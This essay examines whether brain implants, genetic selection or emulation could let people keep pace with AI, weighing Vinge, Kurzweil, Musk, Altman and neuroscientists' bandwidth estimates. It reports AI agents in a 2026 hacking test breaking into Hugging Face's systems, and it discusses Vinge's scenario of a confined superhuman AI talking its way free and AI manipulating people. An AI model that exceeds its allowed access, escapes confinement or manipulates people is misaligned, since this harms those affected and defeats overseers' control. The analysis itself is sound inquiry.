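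Hawking saw a real danger that computers would develop intelligence and take over. He therefore called for urgent work on linking brains directly to computers, so that the machines would "add to human intelligence rather than be in opposition", in the words that Highfield (2001) printed in the Daily Telegraph. This is the competition argument in brief. Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. AI will surpass unenhanced people.
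2. People whom AI surpasses will lose their work or their control over what happens.
3. Nobody will stop AI from advancing.
4. Enhancement can be large enough, and come soon enough, for people to keep up.
5. Enhanced people will remain in charge and will remain themselves.

If all five are true, people have a strong reason to enhance themselves. Hawking asserted the first two and hoped for the fourth. He did not discuss slowing the computers down or ask whether a person with a computer joined to their brain would still make the decisions.

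### Support for the premises

Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In 2016, Elon Musk argued that the exact speed hardly mattered, since any rate of progress in AI would leave people behind "by a lot" (quoted by techyes). On 22 November 2026, Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. An Anthropic researcher had just said that he and Claude, the company's AI system, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

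According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. This is a good objection to the word "superintelligence", but a weaker one to the competition argument, because AI can take a person's job or power without being able to drive.

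Vinge thought people would lose control of a machine far cleverer than they are, because it would no more be their tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Musk has made the same point with house cats and, more recently, chimpanzees. Unlike these animals, though, people are designing the thing that might surpass them, so they can at least try to build machines that do as they are told.

Vinge considered two ways to control a superhuman machine and argued against both. The first was to confine it. He compared this to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that would also set them free. The second was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than machines without them, so competition would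 favour the dangerous models. This second argument holds only if the competition continues, which depends on the premise that nobody will stop or restrain AI.

Vinge was more hopeful about enhancement, which he called "intelligence amplification". He meant anything that makes a person with a computer more capable, from better networks to direct links with the brain. He expected this to be a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. So far, AI has instead advanced much faster than enhancement, and no implant has made a healthy person superhumanly intelligent.

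In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Ray Kurzweil (2001) dismissed genetic engineering as far too slow and welcomed the idea of connecting brains to computers. He proposed making the connection with nanobots, but was even less hopeful about how long this would let people keep pace, giving them only "a couple of additional decades", until about the middle of this century. After that, he expected a merged person's mind to be almost entirely nonbiological, with a "pretty trivial" biological part.

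This creates a problem for the premise that enhanced people will remain in charge and remain themselves. If the biological part of an enhanced person is trivial, it is hard to see why it would be in control. Vinge had a related worry about what fellow-feeling a vastly expanded mind could have for the much smaller mind it used to be.

Kurzweil is less troubled because he does not regard AI as a rival. He argues that its intelligence derives from human intelligence, so our civilization is taking the next step in its own evolution. This may be true of civilization as a whole, but AI could still displace individual people, just as a company can dismiss the founder who created it.

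Kurzweil rejects the idea of a contest between humanity and AI, but he accepts that individuals who decline enhancement can be left behind. Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, a hostile account of these ideas, quotes him as saying that they "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

### Three versions of the argument

In 2017 Musk told a conference in Dubai that a fast link between brain and computer "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem", as Fortune (2017) reports. These two problems are quite different, since an employee can be useful without having any control, and a business owner can keep control while leaving all the work to others.

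In the worker's version of the argument, people want to stay employable and fear that AI will do their jobs better and more cheaply. The species version is about humanity's ability to decide its own future, which could disappear even if everyone remained comfortable.

Supporters of the more ambitious shared-mind version hope that merging would make AI safe, because a partly human mind would share human interests. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the best-known case for it in *The Merge* (2017). He argued that if two species both want to dominate the planet, they will come into conflict. He wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", and thought a merger was probably the best case. Otherwise, he suspected, humanity would be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to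 the main software.

Altman used "merge" loosely. He said it could mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot, and that it had already begun with smartphones and social media. But a close friendship does not turn two minds into one, so most of what he called merging would not give the safety he wanted from it.

The three versions need different things from the same five premises:

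| Premise | Worker's version | Species version | Shared-mind version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people | At the worker's own job, at a lower cost | At the skills that give control | At the skills that give control |
| The surpassed lose out | They lose their work | They lose control | They lose control to any AI that remains separate |
| Nobody stops AI | Employers keep adopting it | Nobody slows it enough for other protections to work | Nobody slows it enough for other protections to work |
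| Enhancement is sufficient | The person is still worth hiring | People can match the most capable AI | The link creates a single mind before separate AI takes over |
| The enhanced stay in charge and stay themselves | They stay themselves, but can have a boss | They stay in charge | Human interests govern the whole mind |

Keeping pace with AI as a worker is the easiest version of the goal to achieve, but it gives the weakest reason for enhancement. In *AI and the Transition Paradox*, Sterri expects AI to leave little demand for most people's labour while creating enormous wealth. Governments could share out that wealth without anyone needing an implant, and Musk himself now predicts a "universal high income". Money would not replace the meaning, mastery and status that Sterri says people also get from work, but an implant would not preserve these either if employers preferred to use AI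 alone.

The species version of the argument requires far greater enhancement. An implant that made a lawyer 20 percent faster might save her job, but it would do almost nothing to keep humanity in control of machines that were thousands of times faster. The outcome also depends on who is enhanced. One of Vinge's reviewers warned him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", in which case a small group of enhanced people might keep control while most people had none.

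The shared-mind version could in principle work even if the biological brain remained slow, so it appeals to people who doubt that neurons can ever keep up with electronics. But the brain's interests would have to direct everything else, which means the human part would need to keep its authority over a much larger machine part.

### Will nobody stop AI?

Vinge argued that AI would continue to advance even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, he wrote, so a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Altman argued more broadly in 2017 that science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow. He may be correct, but his claim would hold whether advanced AI arrived in 2030 or 2130, and the case for urgent enhancement depends on how soon it arrives.

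Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that hard limits on AI would require governments to police the distribution of software all over the world, because people can copy it without limit at almost no cost. The alternatives would be to put every AI data centre under a global institution or to destroy them all. Because these measures would be so coercive, the essay favours letting AI proceed and welcomes brain augmentation as "likely the only way" to keep up, though it concedes that nobody knows whether augmentation would be enough.

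In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems, and he later founded an AI company. By July 2026, however, he had told The Economist that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to. CursDeGuvernare's *Elon Musk, interviu* reports that he also said people probably should not press a stop button if there were one, because the most likely result of AI is abundance for everyone. Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* reports that in the same interview he put the chance of AI contributing to human extinction at 10 to 20 percent.

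The claim that nobody can stop AI is separate from the claim that nobody should. The first is about politics and technology, and the second is about how much risk is worth taking. Someone who wouldn't stop AI even if they could is not the best judge of whether stopping it is possible.

The following months showed that AI companies can slow down when they are frightened enough. In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it stopped training its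 latest models again and promised to resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators. Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Less than two months earlier, Musk had said there was no point in trying to slow AI down.

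None of this has yet removed the competitive pressure that Vinge described. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) explains that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic also released a new model ten days after Amodei's essay. Donald Trump, who would have to support any binding American limit during his presidency, promised at the end of September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The accord he signed with six technology companies that day is voluntary.

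So the premise is too strong if it means that nobody will ever slow AI down, since OpenAI did so at least twice in 2026. A weaker version still holds for now, because each company's pause applied only to itself and no company can be sure that its rivals will wait. That could change if governments agree on enforceable limits. The United States and China are still far from such an agreement, though they announced talks on AI in September.

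The competition argument depends on AI advancing too fast for enhancement to catch up, not on AI being unstoppable. A slowdown would give enhancement more time. If implants need twenty years of development and AI will overtake people in ten, then delaying AI by a decade would close the gap just as well as doubling the speed of work on implants. Anyone who finds the argument convincing therefore has a reason to want AI slowed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw roughly this conclusion when they ask governments to halt AI while people become smarter. Altman's essay also ends with a call for worldwide coordination, which suggests he thinks the outcome can be changed.

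Musk and Altman say that AI is inevitable and that brain interfaces are the answer, and both men stand to profit if people buy these products. Musk has an AI company and a brain-interface company, Neuralink, while Altman runs OpenAI and is behind Merge Labs, another brain-interface company. The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* reports that Merge Labs was valued at $850 million before it had fully launched. These financial interests do not make their argument wrong, and both men worried publicly about AI before they had much AI or brain-interface technology to sell.

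Musk may also be losing interest in keeping people in control. According to Teslarati's summary, he told The Economist that humans would lose meaningful control within about ten years. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October he suggested serving as the "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence might count as success for humanity, if superintelligence then spread beyond Earth. Altman had used the same phrase for the outcome that merging was supposed to prevent. If Musk means it, he has moved some way from the competition argument towards Hans Moravec's acceptance of machines as humanity's heirs.

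### Would merging make AI safe?

Musk has said that people must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, as Axios' *Elon Musk* reports. A faster connection to machines could help a person use an AI system, but it is much less clear why it would change the system's goals.

If an AI has aims of its own, a link to someone's brain gives it more information about that person but doesn't necessarily make it want to help them get what they want. A swindler can understand his victims very well and still cheat them. Hudson (2017) made a related point in reply to Altman, writing that the merge "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them".

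The link might even make matters worse, since an AI that can write signals to a person's brain has a new way to influence them. Musk predicted in October 2026 that extremely persuasive superintelligences would overwhelm many people, possibly including him. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) points out that he gave no evidence that such systems exist. But if he is right that they could overwhelm him through conversation, giving them direct access to his brain seems unwise.

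Suppose instead that the AI has no aims of its own and only carries out the person's wishes. The merged mind would then want whatever the person wants. But the AI would be safe because engineers had made it obedient before anyone connected it to a brain. The same person could have used it safely through a keyboard, though more slowly. Connecting it to the brain lets the person use it faster and perhaps supervise it more closely.

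One of the two better defences of the shared-mind version is that brain data could teach an AI what people value. Hyperdimensional suggests that a system with enough access to someone's brain might express their desires better than they could themselves. This would help engineers, who find it difficult to write human values down. But they would still have to make the AI act on what it had learned, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows how to do this for a superintelligence.

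The other defence is that the human and AI parts would need each other. Vinge drew on the biologist Lynn Margulis, who saw cooperation between organisms as the great driving force of evolution. If an AI could not function without a human brain, it would have good reason to keep that brain healthy. But this protection lasts only as long as the AI depends on the brain, and Kurzweil expects the biological part to become trivial. The protection would therefore weaken as the AI became more powerful.

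Even if human interests prevailed inside the merged mind, they would be the interests of a particular human. Vinge hoped to find that amplifying people was clearly safer than building AI, but he admitted that he could not. Humans evolved through a long history of deadly competition, and he thought a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". Altman reasons that two species will fight if they both want the same thing. People have fought each other over land and power throughout history despite being one species, so merged people would not automatically cooperate.

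A world where some people had merged with AI would also contain AI systems that had never merged with anyone. The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident were not connected to human brains, and companies have every reason to run more such agents, since they are cheaper and easier to copy than people with implants. A merged person might be trustworthy and still have no influence over these agents. To protect everyone else, merged minds would have to be powerful enough to keep unmerged ones in check, so the hope of a shared mind depends on enhanced people keeping pace with AI.

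## Can brain-computer interfaces let people keep pace with AI?

Elon Musk thinks people will fall behind AI partly because they exchange information with computers too slowly. In 2018 he said we have "a bandwidth problem", since "you just can't communicate through your fingers". Bandwidth is the amount of information a connection can carry per second. Musk believes thoughts form much faster than fingers can type them, so a direct link between brain and computer would let people work with AI at something closer to its own speed. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote his remark and call the belief behind it "the Musk illusion". To judge his claim, we need to know what implants can do now and whether slow fingers are what holds people back.

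### How an implant reads the brain

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. When someone tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, fire in a pattern that depends on the movement. These patterns often remain in people with paralysis, even though the signals no longer reach the muscles. An electrode close to a neuron can detect its spikes.

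Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Fierce Biotech's *First Neuralink patient sees some implanted electrodes lose connection*. Surgeons fix the implant in the skull, and a robot inserts the threads into the brain. The implant sends its recordings wirelessly to a computer, where a program called a decoder turns them into commands. Because the decoder first has to learn each person's patterns, the user attempts a series of movements while the program learns which neural spikes go with each movement. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's announcements, participants start by trying to move a hand, but within minutes they forget about the hand and the cursor goes where they want.

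Typing works in much the same way. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), Jude and colleagues tested a system on two people with paralysis. The researchers assigned each letter of an ordinary keyboard to a finger and a position (up, down or curled), according to Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people*. When the participant attempted the movement, the decoder predicted the letter, and a language model corrected the predictions based on which words were likely to come next. The system needed as few as 30 sentences of practice. The faster participant reached 22 words a minute, with 1.6 percent of the words wrong.

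These decoders detect attempted movements, not thoughts in general. Some newer systems can recover the meaning of sentences that people only imagine, but as Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a word may be active in someone's brain because they are about to say it, because they are reading it, or because they have just decided not to say it. Only the user can settle which, so the user has to choose and confirm what is sent. Skipping confirmation would save time, but the system would sometimes send messages the person never meant to send.

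### Writing to the brain

An implant writes to the brain by passing small currents through its electrodes, which makes nearby neurons fire. Writing is harder than reading because the implant has to produce activity the brain can use, and each brain's connections are different. To read an intention, a decoder needs only a sample of the activity that tends to accompany it, and can estimate the rest.

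Researchers have made the most progress with the senses. Jiang cites an experiment in which signals to the brain gave a user a sense of touch and improved their control of a robotic arm. Restoring sight has been much harder. Zheng and Meister wrote that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient was still legally blind, and the main companies had gone out of business, leaving people with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

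That verdict now looks too gloomy. In October 2025, Frank Holz and colleagues published a trial of PRIMA, a retinal chip from Science Corporation, in the New England Journal of Medicine. The chip replaces light-sensitive cells destroyed by age-related macular degeneration, and special glasses project a camera's image onto it. Of the 32 people the researchers tested after a year, 26 could read noticeably smaller letters on an eye chart than before, though they still did not have normal sight.

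Neuralink's Blindsight would bypass the eye and stimulate the visual cortex. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), Musk compares the vision it would first provide to early Atari graphics, and hopes it will eventually surpass natural sight. He said in January that Neuralink was ready to test it in people once regulators agreed. By the end of October, the company had given no date for a human trial.

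Transhumanists often imagine downloading skills such as playing the piano. Jiang argues that a skill like this is closer to a well-practised coordination between a particular brain and body than to a file. A pattern copied from a concert pianist's brain would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, sense of touch and habits of correcting mistakes. An implant might speed up practice by giving better feedback, but the learner would still have to practise. Facts and abstract ideas depend less on the body, and uploading them would matter most for keeping up with AI, but Jiang sets aside whether a device could do this.

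### Getting through the skull

Electrodes inside the brain give the clearest signal because they sit within a fraction of a millimetre of the neurons. They also require surgery, and brain tissue moves, which can dislodge them. In 2024, some of the electrode-bearing threads in Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, slipped out of place. Popular Science reported the problem in *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. The slippage slowed Arbaugh's control of the cursor until engineers changed the software, and he then did better than before.

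Sensors on the scalp avoid surgery, but the skull blurs together the signals of millions of neurons. *Signal Generation, Acquisition, and Processing in Brain Machine Interfaces*, a 2021 review, put typical scalp systems at no more than half a bit per second and commercial implants at under three bits per second. Implants have improved a great deal since. Scalp sensors may improve too, but better software can't recover detail that never reaches them.

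Ultrasound lies between the two. It can follow changes in blood flow deep in the brain, and focused ultrasound can also stimulate neurons, so in principle one technology could both read and write brain activity. But blood flow lags neural activity by a second or more, and bone weakens the sound. Altman's Merge Labs hopes to combine ultrasound with engineered molecules that make neurons easier to detect and influence, so that nothing solid has to enter the brain tissue. In January 2026, when it had a research programme but no product, the company raised about $250 million from investors including OpenAI.

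*AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes Subsense's plan to use nanoparticles in a brain-computer interface. A person would inhale charged particles through the nose, as with an allergy spray, and a cap containing magnetic coils would use them to read or stimulate neurons. The company has raised $27 million and is still testing parts of the system, including some experiments on mice. The cap it displayed in September did not work, and nobody has yet shown that the particles can carry useful signals in a human brain. Kurzweil now advises Subsense, but its particles are not the computerized nanobots he forecasts for the 2030s.

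Max Hodak, Neuralink's former president, founded Science Corporation, which has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. The company's most advanced project is an eye implant, but it is also developing a more unusual device that carries living neurons, which would grow into the brain and form their own connections with it. The company has tried this in mice. This approach comes closer than the others to what a true merger would need, because a grown connection could spread much further than a wire, though it would also be much harder to remove.

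### Neuralink's results in late 2026

Neuralink has grown quickly by the standards of its field. Reuters reported that it had 12 participants in September 2025 and 21 by the following January. On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that it had worked with more than 30, and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin LINK, a larger trial for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) says the trial will measure whether the implant makes people more independent in daily life and stays safe and reliable over the long term. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the FDA has allowed the trial but has not approved the implant, which remains experimental.

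In the best published results, several brain-computer interface users have reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the average range for an able-bodied person using a mouse. One of them, Nick, passed 10 bits per second in his first week and has used a robotic arm to feed himself. Others have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Sebastian, a medical student, uses his implant for as much as 17 hours a day.

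Neuralink says it has recorded no serious adverse events related to the device. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own account, and most participants received their implants recently. The claim also covers only medical harm, so it leaves out failures like the loosening of Arbaugh's threads, which did not seriously injure him. After changes to prevent a repeat, the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants.

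In October, Neuralink's engineers spent three days at the home of a man who can no longer speak. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that he could telephone his wife in a synthetic voice and give instructions to Grok, the AI system from Musk's company xAI. Tesla Mag explains that he starts Grok by thinking of saying "Hey Neuralink" and then thinks of a task, which the system carries out on his computer. Only one person has tried these features, and Neuralink hasn't published figures on their speed or accuracy. The features are a remarkable gain for him, but people who can speak already have something similar on their phones.

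### Are the fingers really the bottleneck?

The scores for cursors and for typing are not directly comparable. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Cursor tests usually treat every target on the screen as equally likely, so picking one of 1,024 squares counts as 10 bits. English text is far more predictable. Readers can often guess the next letter, and each letter carries only about one bit on average. At five letters to a word, a speed in words per minute converts as follows:

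bits per second = words per minute × 5 × 1 ÷ 60.

The table applies this formula to several ways of producing language. It ignores mistakes and the time people spend correcting them.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded handwriting (2021) | 18 | 1.5 |
| Decoded typing, Jude and colleagues (2026) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink's imagined finger movements (2026) | 40 | 3.3 |
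| Decoded speech (2023) | 62 | 5.2 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target for decoded speech | 140 | 11.7 |
| Comfortable spoken narration | 160 | 13.3 |

The fastest implant in the table is about half as fast as a good typist. On 30 October 2026, Musk predicted that Neuralink's implant would be faster than the fastest human speech and typing within a few years, though the company has published no figures to support this. Beating typists is quite plausible, since decoders have improved quickly and meeting Neuralink's target would be enough. Beating speech by a wide margin seems less plausible, because the user would have to think of things to say faster than anyone can say them.

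Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, doubt that brain-computer interfaces can let people keep pace with AI. For many tasks, they estimated how many different outcomes a person could choose between in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter, such as how hard a typist hits a key. A fast typist manages about 10 bits per second, as in the table. The world's best StarCraft player also manages about 10, and a good Tetris player about 7.

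Their best evidence against Musk comes from tasks where the hands have little to do. In blindfolded speedcubing, the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it from memory. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A recent record holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or roughly 12 bits per second, and then needed only slightly longer to make the moves. If slow hands had been the main limit, looking should have taken much less time than moving. Memorizing a shuffled pack of cards gives a similar result. The 2018 record holder took 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second.

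By contrast, the senses deliver about a billion bits per second, and a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister admit that they can't explain why a brain with billions of neurons acts so slowly. They suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second through an implant too.

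Ten bits per second is a rough figure. The researchers' list runs from about 5 for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects, with speech at 13 or 39 depending on how they allow for its predictability. In an earlier experiment, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) found a still lower limit of 3 to 4 bits per second for the mental process that selects what we attend to (*The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*). These differences are too small to support the hope of thinking thousands of times faster.

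The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, quoted in Zimmer (2024), objects that the estimate omits the unconscious signals we use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he finds the argument nearly airtight for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for working with AI.

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, estimates how much information it takes to describe a moving body. Describing someone's posture using 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, and updating it ten times a second takes 14 × log<sub>2</sub>10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. He also imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball left on seeing a cat and right on seeing a dog. Each throw expresses a one-bit decision, but the experience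 of playing is far richer. Angle's company sells high-capacity implants, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but he is right that a paralysed person may want to feel a hand moving and not merely tell a robot to fetch a drink. That is a reason to build high-capacity connections for patients, but it doesn't show that anyone can make decisions faster. Angle himself accepts for the sake of argument that everything a person wants to do would fit through a telephone modem from 1959.

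He also explains why a slow mind might still need a large implant. A speed camera must take a sharp picture to read a number plate, although the plate contains only a few characters. Similarly, thousands of electrodes can make a decoder more accurate without giving the user any more to say. In *SONIC*, a test that uses Paradromics's implant, sheep heard rapid sequences of tones while the implant read more than 200 bits per second from the hearing area of the brain, well above the information rate of human speech. But the sheep were only hearing the tones, so the result shows how much the hardware can record, not how quickly an animal or a person can decide what to communicate.

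Every estimate of human speed comes from people using ordinary bodies to do fixed tasks. Jiang accepts that these tasks might miss a faster stream of plans or ideas inside the brain. He thinks it unlikely to be faster by orders of magnitude, because the brain evolved to control a body and its rhythms fit the speed at which muscles move. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit, but he added that nobody really knows why it exists. Without an explanation for the limit, we can't rule out a way around it.

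When someone works with AI, understanding and judging its output may matter more than bandwidth. Suppose a lawyer uses twenty words to ask an AI system for a contract. Typing the request at 120 words a minute takes about ten seconds, and an implant three times as fast would save less than seven seconds. Checking the contract might take an hour. To shorten that hour, the implant would have to help her understand and judge what she reads, which no brain-computer interface in use today can do.

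### Restoring abilities and adding new ones

All of Neuralink's participants have lost the use of their limbs or their voice, so an implant that matches a keyboard can change their lives. It would not enhance a healthy person, who would undergo brain surgery to get what a keyboard already provides. The most striking results so far reflect how much the users had lost, though implants could enhance healthy people if they became clearly faster than hands.

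Memory implants come closer to enhancement. The best human evidence is from people with severe epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded brain signals from such patients while they tried to remember pictures. They built a mathematical model of how signals passed through the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories, when the patients remembered correctly. They then stimulated the hippocampus with the patterns the model predicted for success. Performance improved by about 35 to 37 percent over each patient's baseline.

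Also in 2018, Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues trained a program to recognize when a patient's brain was about to fail to store a word. The program stimulated the side of the brain only at those moments, which helped the 25 patients recall about 15 percent more words. Timing and location seem to matter a lot, because steady stimulation of the hippocampus and nearby areas made memory worse in 49 patients studied by Joshua Jacobs and colleagues.

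These are real improvements on laboratory tests, but the groups were small. Many people with this kind of epilepsy also have poor memory to begin with, so we don't know whether the stimulation would help someone whose memory works well. The stimulation only helped patients remember pictures and words they had seen in the ordinary way, and didn't put new knowledge into the brain. Remembering a third more would help a student greatly, but her AI system would still have been trained on far more text than she had read.

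### Screens, keyboards and cyborg horses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares favour making people smarter, but they don't think implants will let people keep pace with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people can already get information from the internet into their brains by reading a screen. The visual system is very good at taking in words, so an implant that merely delivered them to another part of the brain would gain nothing. To beat reading, it would have to connect new knowledge with the person's existing beliefs and skills, and Yudkowsky and Soares say scientists are still far from working out the "data format" in which the brain stores these. They think keyboards, mice and steering wheels are similarly hard to beat for sending information out.

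They compare the enhanced human to a cyborg horse built with the technology of 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T. A mechanical horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but engineers would build it long after the car, even if they had started on the horse twenty years earlier. Engineers who add to an old design must respect all its limits, whereas the builders of a car can ignore how horses work. AI researchers have had the same freedom, since they never had to keep a living brain healthy while they improved their systems.

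The comparison is persuasive about the order in which these inventions are likely to arrive. It is less useful for deciding whether a person needs to match a machine's speed to direct it, since riders control horses that are faster than they are. But riders can do that because they are more intelligent than horses. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that AI would benefit from any connection that benefited us. If an implant let somebody run ten computers at once by thinking, an AI might run a million, and do so ten thousand times faster.

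A defender of implants can reply that the link's real promise is to make new kinds of thought possible, and that the argument so far treats it only as a better keyboard. With a screen, we read an AI system's work only after it has finished and put the result into words. A two-way link might share partial results while the person was still thinking, perhaps as a feeling that one step of an argument was weak or a direct sense of a shape in more than three dimensions. Angle suggests that engineers might find levels of processing in the brain, between raw sensation and final decision, where a small amount of data would produce a rich experience. If so, the modest bandwidth of an implant would matter much less.

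The most valuable change would be the ability to think about several things at once. Markus Meister told Scientific American that if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second, the gap between the brain's inputs and its output would be smaller. That would raise a person's total to 10,000 bits per second without speeding up any single thought. He calls it a deep mystery why we can't do this. In their paper, he and Zheng suggest it may be because brains first evolved to steer an animal that could be in only one place at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider lines of play one by one, though they would gain a lot from examining several together.

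This reply is coherent, and nobody has refuted it. But if the AI half of the link did the extra thinking and sent the person a summary, the person would still have only one train of thought, with the AI as an adviser. The extra thoughts would be the person's own only if the biological brain took part in all of them, which it may be unable to do. No one has shown even the simplest version of this in a human. Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that a partial understanding of the brain's "data format" might help AI researchers build smarter machines before brain scientists could finish their work.

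Researchers could test the claim fairly directly by giving healthy volunteers hard problems and the same AI system, once through an implant and once through a screen, and seeing whether the implant helped them solve problems that the screen did not. No company has published such a comparison, and none is likely to while surgeons can justify the operation only for people who are seriously ill.

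## Could genetic enhancement or brain emulation arrive in time?

Besides using brain implants, people might keep pace with AI by raising their intelligence biologically, mainly through genetics, or by emulating human brains on fast computers. Clinics already offer a weak form of genetic enhancement, but the resulting children take two decades to grow up. Emulating an adult's brain would avoid that delay, but nobody can do it yet.

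### Choosing among embryos

Intelligence depends partly on thousands of genetic variants, most of which have a tiny effect. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of the variants a person or embryo carries. Parents who have several embryos from in vitro fertilization (IVF) can pay a company to score them, then ask the clinic to implant the embryo with the highest score.

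A short formula gives the average benefit over picking an embryo at random:

expected gain = expected maximum of *n* draws × accuracy × spread among siblings.

The first term is how many standard deviations above average the best of *n* random draws tends to be. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so each extra embryo helps less than the one before. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and the trait, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The spread is the standard deviation among children of the same parents.

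Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, worked out an ideal case, with a spread of 7.5 IQ points and a perfect predictor. Choosing the best of ten embryos then gives

1.54 × 1 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 IQ points.

*Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, compares this gain to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. A child who would otherwise have been average would outscore nearly four in five people. That is a large benefit for one family, but it would not take anyone beyond the range of ordinary human ability.

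Real predictors are much less accurate, and their measured accuracies need a different spread in the formula. The 7.5 points cover only the differences that genes cause, but researchers usually measure a predictor's accuracy against IQ, which also depends on environment and luck. Genetic variance among siblings is about half that among unrelated people, so the right spread is the population standard deviation of IQ, 15 points, divided by √2, or about 10.6.

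The accuracy figure should also come from comparisons between siblings. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that a score tested on unrelated people can pick up genes that are merely common in well-off families. Those genes don't help parents choose among their own embryos, which would all grow up in the same family.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical analysis, reports that published scores explain 4.9 percent of the variance in IQ within families. Accuracy is the square root of that share, or 0.22. In *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, Lin and Plomin (2025) report a score that explained 12 percent of the variance by early adulthood, an accuracy of 0.35. That accuracy is for the population and may be lower among siblings.

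The highest accuracy estimate comes from a company that sells embryo scores. Its researchers tested their predictor on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database, and found an accuracy of 0.36 within families. The intelligence test had only 13 questions and took a few minutes, so its results were noisy, which lowers the measured accuracy. After correcting for this noise and adding a smaller American sample, the researchers estimated the accuracy at 0.45.

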